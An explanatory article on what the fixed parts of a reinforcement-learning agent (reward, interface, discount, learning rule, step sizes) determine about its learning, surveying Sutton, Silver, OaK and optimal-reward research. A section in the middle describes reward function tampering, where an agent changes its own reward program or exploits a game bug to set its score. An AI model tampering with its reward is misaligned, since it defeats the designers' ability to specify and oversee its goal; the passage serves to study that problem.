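# What the fixed parts of a reinforcement-learning agent determine about what it learns

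## Which parts of a learning agent are fixed, and in what sense

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts on its surroundings, observes what follows and receives a number, the reward, that rates how things are going. With experience, it shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Such agents have beaten world champions at Go and at video games. Learning changes much of an agent, but some parts stay fixed. A designer decides beforehand what the agent can perceive, which actions it can take, what earns reward and how experience changes its behaviour. Researchers disagree about how far these decisions determine what the agent ends up doing, and about which of them a designer should make at all.

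Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces this arrangement to a 1948 report in which Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system". When Turing's machine had no instruction for a situation, it would tentatively enter one at random and act on it. A pain stimulus cancelled all tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus made them permanent. Experience changed the entries but not the rule for keeping or cancelling them. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran a computer simulation of reinforcement learning in a neural network, and by 1959 Arthur Samuel had a checkers program that improved by playing itself. By Barto's account, most researchers then drifted away from trial-and-error learning, some without noticing. Barto and his doctoral student Richard Sutton took it up again around 1980, while examining the physiologist Harry Klopf's hypothesis that single neurons act to maximise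 a local analogue of pleasure.

The drifting researchers studied error correction, which differs from learning by reward in a way that affects what a designer fixes. An error measures the gap between an output and the correct output, so somebody must know the correct output. A reward only evaluates, and Barto points out that the critic issuing it can base it on the consequences, without information about which action was right or even which action the agent took. Fixing the reward therefore does not by itself fix the agent's behaviour.

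### The loop and its terms

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define the parts of this loop exactly in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. An interface is a pair (A, O), where A is the set of actions the agent can send (at least two) and O is the set of observations it can receive (at least one). A history is the record of the exchange so far, a₀o₁a₁o₂ and so on, and H is the set of all possible histories. An environment is a function e : H × A → Δ(O) that takes the history and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible next observation. Δ(O) is the set of probability distributions over O. An agent is a function λ : H → Δ(A) that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next action.

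On this definition, an agent includes its own learning. A program that plays badly in its first thousand games and well afterwards is still one function λ, which gives better action probabilities after long histories than after short ones. Abel and colleagues therefore see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. In ordinary usage, though, a policy is the agent's current way of choosing actions, and learning replaces one policy with another. Two more terms describe learning in this sense. An agent basis is a set of behaviours to select from, such as all the settings of one neural network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it). A learning rule is a function σ from histories to members of the basis, which picks the next behaviour after each new experience. A common example is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time in whichever direction improves a score.

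The reward function r : A × O → ℝ assigns a number to each pair of action and observation. The definition allows this function to be a routine inside the agent, or the number to arrive as part of the observation. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, let the reward depend on the whole history as well. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) have the environment send reward through a separate channel. They argue that a goal built into the agent would limit it to that goal, and that explaining a goal in words requires an agent that understands language. With a reward channel, the agent always seeks reward, so its goal is fixed in a narrow sense, but the goal is flexible in a broad sense because anything may trigger the reward.

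Rewards arrive over time, so someone has to choose how to add them up. The usual sum is the return, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, counting from the present step. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from then on if it follows a given policy. Abel and colleagues also allow other measures of performance, such as the long-run average reward per step. The choice of measure can determine which of two agents counts as better. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that picks at random between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward 1 with an agent that takes the first action for 100 rounds and the second for the next 4,900. After 100 rounds the random agent is ahead by about 50 to 0, but after 5,000 it is behind by about 2,500 to 4,900. Legg and Hutter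 avoid using γ by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which builds the time preference into the environment instead of the formula.

Much of the theory works with a simpler model, the Markov decision process, in which the environment has a state and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. If the agent can observe the state, it doesn't need to remember anything earlier, so a policy need only map states to probabilities of actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The state is the position of everything on the grid, and the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The definitions with histories cover Markov decision processes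 as well as environments in which the agent can observe only part of the state.

### What the designer sets and what adapts

OpenAI Five, the OpenAI program that beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, illustrates how many decisions come before any learning. The settings below come from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019).

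| Part | What the designer decides | Setting in OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | What the agent observes | About 16,000 values per step, taken from the game engine and not from the screen |
| Actions | What the agent can do | 8,000 to 80,000 options on an average step, depending on the character |
| Time step | How often the agent acts | Every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second |
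| Reward function | What earns reward | Winning, plus further signals for such things as resources collected and characters dying |
| Agent basis | Which behaviours are available | All weight settings of a network with about 159 million parameters |
| Learning rule | How experience changes behaviour | Proximal Policy Optimization, which makes actions likelier when they turn out better than predicted |
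| Memory and computation | What the agent can retain, and how much calculation goes into training | A memory layer of 4,096 units; about 770 petaflop/s-days by the championship match |

The discount factor also belongs on the list, as does any behaviour that is scripted rather than learned. In OpenAI Five, hand-written scripts set the order in which characters bought items and controlled the courier that delivered them. Berner and colleagues believe the agent could eventually have done better without the scripts. They also admit that they set many details, some of them large, for historical reasons or after only preliminary trials.

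The reward in the table differs from the company's goal, which was to maximise the probability of beating professional players. The designers included the extra signals in the reward because, in their experience, training needed them.

The other parts of the agent adapt, most obviously the policy. Most agents also keep value estimates, which indicate whether a position is promising long before the final reward arrives. Some learn a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action. A neural network also learns features, the intermediate quantities it computes from raw observations, such as one that detects the pattern of pixels marking an enemy.

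Even a simple agent has both fixed and adaptive parts. Lu and colleagues describe a simplified version of DQN, an agent built to play arcade games from the screen image. A network estimates the value of each joystick action from the last M images. At every step, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights using a store of the agent's N most recent experiences. The agent takes a random action with probability ε, to explore, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The designer chooses M, N, ε and the training algorithm, and these stay fixed while the weights change.

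### Two doors and a light

A toy problem can show the effect of changing one of these parts at a time. An agent chooses between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 at once, and the right door gives a reward of 2 after three steps. The rewards and the learning rule stay the same, and only the discount factor γ changes. When γ is 0.9, the right door is worth 2 × 0.9³ = 1.458, so an agent that maximises its return chooses it. When γ is 0.5, the right door is worth only 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25, so the agent chooses the left door. The two doors are worth the same when γ³ = 0.5, which is at a γ of about 0.79.

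Changing the length of a time step can produce the same reversal, because the discount factor applies per step and so discounts a given number of seconds more heavily when steps are shorter. Suppose the discount factor stays at 0.9 but the agent acts three times as often. The wait behind the right door now lasts nine steps, the reward there is worth 2 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.77, and the agent goes left. To restore the old preference, the designer would have to raise the discount factor to about 0.965, the cube root of 0.9.

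In a version without the delay, one door gives a reward of 2 each round and the other gives 0. A fair coin decides which, and a light comes on above the rewarding door before the agent chooses. An agent with a light sensor can learn to follow the light and earn 2 a round. Without the sensor, its expected reward is 1 whichever door it opens. It still finds out the reward after each round, but earlier coin tosses carry no information about the next one. No learning rule can raise the expected reward above 1 a round, however much computation it uses, although a short run may average more by luck.

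The sensor alone does not guarantee the 2, because other fixed parts can waste it.

- **Memory.** Let the light go out one step before the doors open. An agent whose policy reads only the latest observation is back at an average of 1, while one that reads the last two can still earn 2.
- **Agent basis.** Restrict the basis to "always left" and "always right", and let the learning rule pick between them before the light comes on, going by past payments. The light is in plain view, and the average is 1.
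- **Exploration.** Restore everything, and let the agent take a random action with probability 0.1, as the simplified DQN might. It will open the wrong door once in twenty rounds and average 1.9, no matter how long it trains.

These parts limit the agent in different ways. Changing the discount factor changes which behaviour is best. The missing sensor lowers the maximum reward any agent could earn but doesn't change the goal. The constant exploration rate keeps the agent slightly below a maximum it could otherwise reach. Someone who saw only the low average reward could not tell which part was responsible.

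### Three meanings of "fixed"

In the plainest usage, a fixed part is one that the agent's own learning does not change. Arguments about such parts tend to conflate three stronger claims: that someone set the part before the agent ran, that it stays constant, and that the agent's actions cannot affect it. One of these claims can be true without another. For example, an exploration rate that falls on a schedule is set in advance but not constant. If engineers freeze a network's weights after training, the weights are constant from then on, although nobody chose them in advance.

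OpenAI Five is a large-scale example of an agent whose design changed during training. In a single training run from June 2018 to April 2019, Berner and colleagues performed more than twenty operations they call "surgery", each of which changed the design and transferred the trained agent to the new version. They added observations, actions and items, and removed other observations, including some they labelled "cheating". In August 2018 they doubled the size of the memory layer, which increased the network from about 44 million parameters to about 157 million. Valve, the publisher of Dota 2, periodically released new versions of the game, and the team moved the agent to one of them only eight days before the championship match.

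Surgery was meant to change the design without losing skill. When the engineers enlarged a layer, they gave the new units random incoming connections and set the outgoing ones to zero. This expanded the agent basis, but the larger network at first chose every action with the same probability as the smaller one. Training could later put the new units to use. The reward function changed least, as the team wrote it at the start and made only minor adjustments later.

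OpenAI Five's interface changed during the run, but the agent made none of those changes and had no way to make them. The formal definitions assume a single pair (A, O), so they do not describe the run as a whole, which used a series of such pairs.

In the mathematics, no action can alter the reward function r, but in a real system the reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, as Everitt and colleagues point out. The designer wrote the program before the agent ran, and it may stay the same as long as nobody touches it. But if the agent acts in the same world that contains the computer, some sequence of actions may change the program. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) concludes that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, because certain sequences of actions would physically replace the implementation.

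In the rocks and diamonds example, the reward with one diamond and two rocks in the goal area is 1 − 2 = −1 per step. Suppose the agent can reach a switch that makes the program add rocks instead of subtracting them. With the switch pressed, the reward for the same arrangement is 3 per step, so an agent that maximises the reward it receives has a reason to press it. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to tamper if it can change the reward function and the change increases the reward it observes. The switch is hypothetical, but they also cite a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to set its own score.

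Legg and Hutter wrote in 2006 that if an agent had complete control over its rewards, the framework would become meaningless, because the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward forever. They thought the most accurate model would have three components: the agent, the environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For convenience, they treated the goal system as part of the environment. This is harmless in the formal model, where the agent can influence the environment only through e and cannot rewrite r. In a physical machine, engineers have to keep the reward function out of the agent's reach, and a proof about agents that maximise r holds only to the extent that they succeed.

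Researchers hold four main views on what a designer should fix. Some would fix only the reward, the interface and a general way of learning, and let the agent learn everything else from experience. Others would design the reward to suit the particular learner, even where it then differs from the designer's goal. A third group would have the agent treat reward as evidence about a goal that it does not fully know, and a fourth would leave almost every part open to change. They disagree about whether a single number can express every goal, how far a fixed reward determines what an agent learns, what the choice of interface determines, and whether learning ever stops.

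## The view that only the reward, the interface and a general way of learning should be fixed

Richard Sutton, David Silver and colleagues, who have worked at the University of Alberta and the AI company DeepMind, think a designer should fix very little and leave the agent to learn what objects there are, which skills are worth having and how people behave. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) want the initial design to be as simple, general and scalable as possible, so that the agent becomes complex only by spending a long time in a complex world.

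### Goals as sums of reward

A designer can fix a goal by fixing a reward only if rewards can express the goal. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be well described as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Taha dates the hypothesis to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

Because the reward is a single number, a designer who cares about two things has to decide how much each counts relative to the other. Suppose a dishwashing robot gets 1 point for each clean plate and loses 20 for each plate it breaks. Working fast cleans 10 more plates an hour than working slowly, but breaks one more plate every four hours. On average, the robot gains 10 points and loses 5 an hour by hurrying, so it should hurry. If the penalty were 50, it would lose 12.5 points an hour and should slow down. The designer's choice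 of penalty therefore determines how fast the robot should work, though the designer may not notice this.

The hypothesis is only about what rewards can describe. A suitable reward function may exist for a goal even if nobody knows how to write it, and an agent may fail to learn from a reward function that describes the goal perfectly. Even this claim holds only under certain conditions, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) aims to specify completely. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

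### Abilities that arise because they serve the reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a different and stronger claim about what follows from pursuing a goal. They propose that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. An agent that gets good at collecting one simple reward in a rich environment would therefore acquire perception, memory, language and social skill in the process.

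In both of their examples, the agent has no separate objective for memory or language. The first is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them and remember where they are. It also has to mislead other squirrels about the hiding places, which takes a kind of social intelligence. The second is a kitchen robot that receives a reward for cleanliness. It must tell clean utensils from dirty ones, and it would do better if it could also predict a mess from what people were saying or persuade young children to make less mess.

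Researchers have more often studied each ability as a separate problem with its own objective. Silver and colleagues think this approach leaves out why an animal has the ability. For example, an objective for telling crocodiles from logs doesn't include the animal's goal of not being eaten. Studying abilities separately also means that somebody has to fit them together.

Silver and colleagues' main evidence is Go. Researchers used to work separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and had great difficulty combining the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned all of these together from a reward that was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It also found new opening sequences. The same method learned other abilities in chess and shogi. All three games are small worlds with exact rules, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than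 the environments animals face.

They also expect similar abilities to emerge under many different rewards. An agent that received +1 for every round pebble it collected might need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation. If they are right, the reward determines what the agent uses its abilities for, but the environment has more influence than the reward on which abilities it acquires.

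Silver and colleagues hypothesise that many possible rewards would lead an agent to learn language, even if nobody rewards language itself, because language helps the agent collect those rewards. They say this is much stronger than the claim that any behaviour can be encoded in a reward, which they grant. A designer can make almost any behaviour the best one by rewarding it directly, for example by giving a reward of 1 for each grammatical sentence. If "reward is enough for language" meant only this, the claim would be circular. It would be true of every behaviour and would explain none of them.

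That answers the charge of circularity as far as the choice of reward goes, but the argument is still partly circular. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that does well at maximising reward, perhaps using undiscovered algorithms. If no agent can do well in some environment without language, then a good agent there has language by definition. The claims that could be false are that real environments require these abilities under simple rewards and that some practical learning method can find them. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, disputes the hypothesis for knowledge, perception, language and several other abilities. Silver and colleagues trace the treatment of language as reward maximisation to behaviourism, the psychology of B. F. Skinner, but point out that a reinforcement-learning agent can build and use an internal state.

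The hypothesis also does not specify how long learning takes. For example, an agent might receive a reward of 1 only for opening a door, which requires ten button presses in the right order on a panel with four buttons. This reward function makes entering the code the best behaviour, but an agent that presses at random succeeds only about once in 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) attempts, and it receives no reward for partial progress.

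Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience an agent needs, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. They reply that the agent can learn from more than the reward, for instance from its value estimates, its world model or the behaviour of others. An agent that saw someone enter the door's code could open the door on its first attempt. But whether an agent can learn by watching depends on its sensors, memory and learning rule, so these fixed parts matter more if it is to learn this way. Silver and colleagues themselves write that the speed of learning depends on the algorithm and its inductive biases, meaning its built-in leanings towards some solutions.

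They also make an exception for knowledge that an agent needs before it has any experience. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn that lions are dangerous. Evolution supplies such knowledge in animals, and a designer would have to supply it in a machine. They expect learned knowledge to matter more, relative to built-in knowledge, as environments get richer and lives get longer.

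### Why they want so little built in

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, uses the history of AI to argue against building designers' knowledge into an agent. He says that such knowledge always helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that progress later stalls and the breakthrough comes from people who instead scaled up search and learning. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat methods that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

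Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power were constant, which makes adding knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period they get far more computation, and methods that can use it overtake the others. He therefore wants designers to "build in only the meta-methods", meaning methods for finding things out.

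This argument relies on prominent cases that Sutton picked, and it depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. His cases also contain more built-in knowledge than his lesson suggests. The vision systems he praises retain convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter everywhere in an image. That builds in the knowledge that an object is the same object wherever it appears. AlphaZero could plan because it was given the rules of its games. The lesson supports building in less knowledge, but it doesn't establish how much less.

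A second argument, the big world hypothesis, would apply even if computation stopped getting cheaper. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, described it in a 2024 paper with him, and both men explain it in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Two of the largest systems in the world could not model each other completely, since each is as complex as the other. Any agent's knowledge is therefore a very rough approximation, and the agent does best to fit it to the part of the world it is in now.

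Suppose an agent's entire knowledge is one adjustable number. The right value is +1 in one region and −1 in another, and the agent alternates between them every 1,000 steps but cannot observe which region it is in. The best number to fix in advance is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 on every step. If the agent instead corrects a tenth of its error after each step, its error is 2 when it enters a new region, then 1.8, then 1.62 and so on, and its squared error averages about 0.02. If its designers let it learn in the first region and then froze it at +1, its squared error would average 2, twice what it would be if the agent had never learned and stayed at 0.

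A larger agent that could see where it was would store both numbers and have nothing more to learn. The big world hypothesis is that in the real world no agent is large enough to do this for everything that matters. Researchers have usually formalised the idea by explicitly limiting the agent's capacity. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* criticises such limits as potentially ad hoc and describes a setting in which an agent of any capacity is constrained because it is part of the environment.

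The big world hypothesis is a strong reason to let an agent keep learning, but a weaker reason to leave out initial knowledge, because a rough approximation can still be a good starting point.

### How OaK makes its own abstractions

Sutton's design for an agent based on these principles is called OaK, short for options and knowledge. It is the eleventh of the twelve steps in the Alberta Plan, and he gave a talk on it in 2025. The talk's abstract, in *The OaK Architecture* (Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, 2025), describes three special features: every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions by repeating a five-step progression.

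1. The agent constructs features by combining ones it already has, and ranks them by how useful they are. Suppose one useful feature has a high value when the tap is running.
2. It makes a subtask out of each of the highest-ranked features. In the subtask, the robot collects its ordinary rewards and receives a bonus at the end, which is larger if the feature is high when it stops.
3. It learns to solve the subtask. The result is an option, which consists of a policy and a condition for stopping. Here the policy gets the tap running, and the option then ends.
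4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts the state the option will end in and the total reward along the way.
5. It plans with the model. Washing up might take two minutes at ten motor commands a second, or 1,200 commands. With options, the robot can think it through as going to the sink, turning on the tap and scrubbing.

The subtask keeps the ordinary rewards so that the agent doesn't pursue the feature regardless of the penalties along the way. If a running tap gives a bonus of 10, and the shortest route to the sink crosses broken glass for a penalty of 15, that route is worth −5, while a detour with a penalty of 3 is worth 7. An agent that learned from the bonus alone would have no reason to avoid the glass.

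Sutton and colleagues' Oak adds selection to this progression. The agent continually assesses how useful each feature, subtask, option and model is. If a model never helps in planning, the agent eventually deletes it together with its option and subtask, and tries a subtask based on a feature it has not yet used for one. Options improve the agent's plans, which in turn provide evidence about which features were worth having. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says he leaves all this to the agent because the right abstractions depend on the world it is in, so nobody can specify them in advance.

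OaK is still a plan. In 2022 Sutton and colleagues described the last steps as less concrete than the rest. Their open problems included how an agent should learn its perception and how it should plan with approximate models. In 2026 Sutton still spoke of implementing the architecture as something that would happen if everything went right.

### A step size for every weight

The step size determines how far a learner moves a weight after an error. An expert usually sets one step size for the whole system, using what they know about the problem. Sutton and colleagues want an algorithm to set a separate step size for each weight instead, so that weights on relevant features would change quickly and weights on irrelevant ones slowly. This would also protect old knowledge, because most weights in a large network would have tiny step sizes and a new example would hardly change them.

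Among the existing algorithms they cite is one that Sutton published in 1992, IDBD, which stands for Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta. It works on a learner that predicts a target y* by a weighted sum of its inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and so makes an error δ = y* − y. For each weight wᵢ it keeps two more numbers. One is βᵢ, the logarithm of that weight's step size. The other is hᵢ, a fading record of the weight's recent changes. After each example it makes four updates, in this order:

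- βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ
- αᵢ ← exp(βᵢ)
- wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ
- hᵢ ← hᵢ [1 − αᵢxᵢ²]⁺ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

The brackets with the plus sign mean that a negative value counts as 0. The third line is the ordinary correction of the weight, except that each weight has its own step size, αᵢ. The first line is the learning about learning, because it adjusts that step size. If the present correction, δxᵢ, has the same sign as the recent changes recorded in hᵢ, the weight has been moving in one direction and still hasn't moved far enough, so its step size grows. If the signs differ, the weight probably overshot, and its step size shrinks.

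The rule comes from gradient descent on the squared error. The record hᵢ estimates how much the current weight would differ if βᵢ had been slightly larger all along. Multiplying hᵢ by δxᵢ therefore gives, up to a constant factor, the change in βᵢ that would reduce the error. The algorithm measures that error before it trains on the example, so each new example first tests the step sizes.

The remaining constant is θ, the meta step size, which controls how fast the step sizes themselves change. Suppose αᵢ is 0.05, xᵢ is 1, δ is 2, and hᵢ has reached 0.4, roughly its value after four or five errors of that size. If θ is 0.01, βᵢ rises by 0.008 and the step size grows by about 0.8%. At that rate, the step size would take about 87 examples to double. With a θ of 0.1, it would take about nine. The algorithm doesn't change θ, and any rule added to change it would also need a constant.

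The designer still benefits, because one number now governs how a million step sizes adapt, one for each weight. The hope is that a single setting of this number will work across many problems, so that expert knowledge of any one problem no longer matters much.

### What OaK still fixes

The same division between a learned quantity and a fixed rule for learning it runs through the whole design.

| Part of OaK | What experience determines | What the designer fixes |
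|---|---|---|
| Features | Which features exist and how they rank | How the agent generates and scores them, and how many it can hold |
| Subtasks | Which features become subtasks | The recipe of ordinary reward plus a bonus for ending when the feature is high |
| Options | The policy and when it stops | The algorithm that learns them |
| Models | Where each option leads and what it earns | That a model predicts an end state and a total reward |
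| Step sizes | One value for each weight | The rule that adapts them, and its meta step size |
| Overall goal | Nothing | A single reward number, and the way to add it up over time |

The designer also fixes the interface, the length of a time step, and the division of the agent into perception, policies, value functions and a model of the world. The plan's eventual objective is the long-run average reward per step, which removes the discount factor, but the designer still chooses that objective for the agent.

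In OaK, the agent chooses which feature to pursue, but every subtask has the same form. The agent tries to stop when the chosen feature is high, and the ordinary reward still counts along the way. Keeping water at an even temperature for an hour doesn't directly fit this form. To pursue it, the agent would first have to construct a feature that is high once the hour has gone well. Since the agent builds its own features, this may not be much of a restriction, but how much of one it is depends on the fixed method for constructing them.

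Fixing a general way of learning is consistent with the Bitter Lesson, which allows designers to build in meta-methods. A general learning method is a meta-method, and it contains no information about particular environments such as kitchens. Sutton and colleagues want such methods to run the same way on every time step, with no special training period, so in their design the methods are constant over time as well as chosen in advance by the designer.

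The goal is the only item in the table that experience does not help determine, and Silver and Sutton have since made it less fixed. In 2021, Silver and colleagues allowed people to supply the reward through a thumbs-up, a questionnaire or a remark, so that an agent could pursue "I'll know it when I see it" goals. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Silver and Sutton, goes further and proposes that user feedback adapt the reward itself. The designer then fixes the rule that turns feedback into reward. Users are part of the agent's environment, so its actions can affect the feedback they give.

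Human feedback is also hard to reconcile with the Alberta Plan, which gives low priority to human assistance because it typically doesn't scale with computation. If a robot issues ten commands a second for eight hours a day and a person inspects it once a day, each inspection covers 288,000 commands. The agent would have to work out most of what went right or wrong without the inspector.

### The objection from language models

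Large language models look like a counterexample to this view, because they start with an enormous amount of human knowledge, taken from text, and have been extremely successful. Sutton and Javed addressed this objection in 2026, when they founded Oak Lab, a company meant to build agents that learn from their own experience. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reported the founding in July and the company's hope of one day running an agent on 20 watts of power.

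In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the Bitter Lesson. He counts them as positive because their makers found a way to use vastly more computation, by training on the internet. But he argues that they become a negative example once they run short of internet text, since the world is much bigger than what people have written about it. His first point is stronger. A general learning method extracted the models' knowledge from data, which is close to what Sutton recommended in 2019, whereas early chess researchers tried to write knowledge in by hand. It is harder to settle whether human data is now holding the models back.

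His interviewers suggested that companies could generate artificial data when human data runs out. Javed replied that people still have to decide which artificial data is good. If someone wanted a drone that could fly by echolocation, like a bat, experts would first have to work out the right data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them. The interviewers then brought up self-driving cars, which several companies train mainly in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator and to keep correcting it against the real world. He would have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. He thus accepts that engineer-built simulators work where a company can afford the engineers, but objects that most problems will never get them.

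Neither man opposes prior knowledge itself. Sutton says in the interview that prior and learned knowledge "should be friends", and that they have been at odds only in practice. He had already written in 2019 that the two need not conflict. Javed accepts any amount of training before release. They object to the weights no longer changing afterwards. A model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change its weights. Javed considers the code editor Cursor a partial exception because, as he understands it, Cursor updates a model's weights using large batches of its users' data. He wants a model that can learn from a single user.

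Put this way, the view allows a designer to build in as much knowledge as they like, as long as later learning can overwrite it. A language model's weights would then be a starting point until the company freezes them, which makes them a fixed part of the system.

According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton has also argued that generative AI imitates well but is incapable of real discovery because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. This argument is least convincing where a program can do the evaluating. In mathematics, software such as Lean can check each step of a formal proof. Sutton himself treats mathematics as a special case, because people already know exactly what each step does.

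The alternative is still unproven. With present methods, updating a network one example at a time damages what it has already learned. Sutton calls this "totally curable" by giving each weight its own step size and steadily introducing new random units, as in the continual backprop algorithm. Javed doesn't think anyone could simply apply such methods to an existing language model. The model would have to learn from scratch so that it could learn its step sizes along with everything else, and he expects results to get worse before they get better.

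## The view that the reward should be designed to suit the learner

In Sutton and Silver's view, the designer uses the reward to specify what they want, and the agent works out how to get it. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Jonathan Sorg of the University of Michigan, together with Andrew Barto, think this uses one function both to measure how well an agent has done and to guide what it learns. A designer could use a separate function for each purpose. They argue that this is often better, because every real agent has limits, and a reward that suits those limits can get the designer more of what they want than rewarding that directly. The disagreement is partly among co-authors, since Singh also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, and Barto wrote a textbook with Sutton that warns against using the reward in this way.

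### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of reward as an optimisation problem, with evolution as their model. What an animal finds rewarding differs from how many offspring it leaves, but natural selection favours reward systems that lead to offspring. In their simulations, a fitness function F takes the place of offspring and scores the whole history of an agent's life. For an engineer, F would be the designer's goal. An optimal reward function r* is then

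r* = arg max over r ∈ R of E[F(h)], where e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

Here A is an agent whose parts are all fixed except its reward function, R is the set of candidate reward functions, and P is a probability distribution over environments. To score a reward function r, one draws an environment e from P, runs A there for one lifetime as it learns from r, and applies F to the resulting history h. The optimal reward function is the one in R with the highest average score over many such lifetimes.

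The agent searches for good behaviour within one lifetime, while the designer (or evolution) searches for a good reward function across many lifetimes. R normally includes a reward function that rewards exactly what F measures, so the best function in R must do at least as well on average. This is true by definition, but it is a weak guarantee. It doesn't establish how much there is to gain, it depends on somebody being able to find the best candidate, and it covers only environments drawn from P.

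### Rewards for water, boxes and bait

In the first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms. One corner holds food and another holds water. Their locations vary between environments but stay the same throughout an agent's lifetime. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and hunger returns one step after a meal. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

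The agent uses Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after each step it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the next state, α is the step size and γ is 0.99. As in the simplified DQN, ε is the probability of a random action.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. They scored each reward function at the best of several settings of α and ε, so that none scored poorly merely because the settings didn't suit it. The best reward function gave 1.0 for being thirsty only, 0.5 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only and −0.05 for being both. The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the gap of 0.04 between the last two numbers, which amounts to a penalty for thirst, matters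 most. Every reward function that scored higher than the best one based on food alone had such a penalty. Some larger penalties kept the agent free of thirst for longer, but it then ate less.

An agent rewarded only for food could in principle still learn the value of water, because Q-learning gradually passes the value of a meal back to the steps that led to it. The extra reward saves time, which matters because the agent's life is finite. Part of the advantage over the simplest rewards probably comes from increased exploration. The agent's value estimates start near 0, so a small negative reward for an ordinary hungry step pushes the estimates for familiar actions below 0, and the agent tries unfamiliar ones. A reward of 0 for hunger doesn't have this effect, and the best reward of that kind did very poorly.

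The other experiment has two boxes in place of food and water. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it in the step after opening the box. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. In one condition, there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reports that, of 54,000 reward functions, the best one for this condition penalised hunger by 0.05 a step, but by only 0.01 when a box was half open. This made opening boxes worthwhile even when they were empty. The agent therefore practised for 10,000 steps and was ready when the food arrived, while an agent rewarded only for food had to start learning then.

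The two agents also behaved differently. With the best reward, the agent ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. With the best food-only reward, it mostly stayed near one box and waited for the box to close. Other rewards made the agent open boxes more often, but it then didn't eat.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, found that the best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. His agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry an uneaten worm across the grid to catch a fish, worth 1. It needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

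- **Up to about 12,000 steps**, the best reward is slightly positive for worms and zero for fish.
- **Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps**, it is high for worms and strongly negative for fish, although the designer values a fish at 25 worms. The agent could learn to fish, but it wouldn't have long enough afterwards to make up for the time spent learning.
- **From 26,000 steps**, it is high for fish and strongly negative for worms, which keeps the agent from eating its bait on the way.

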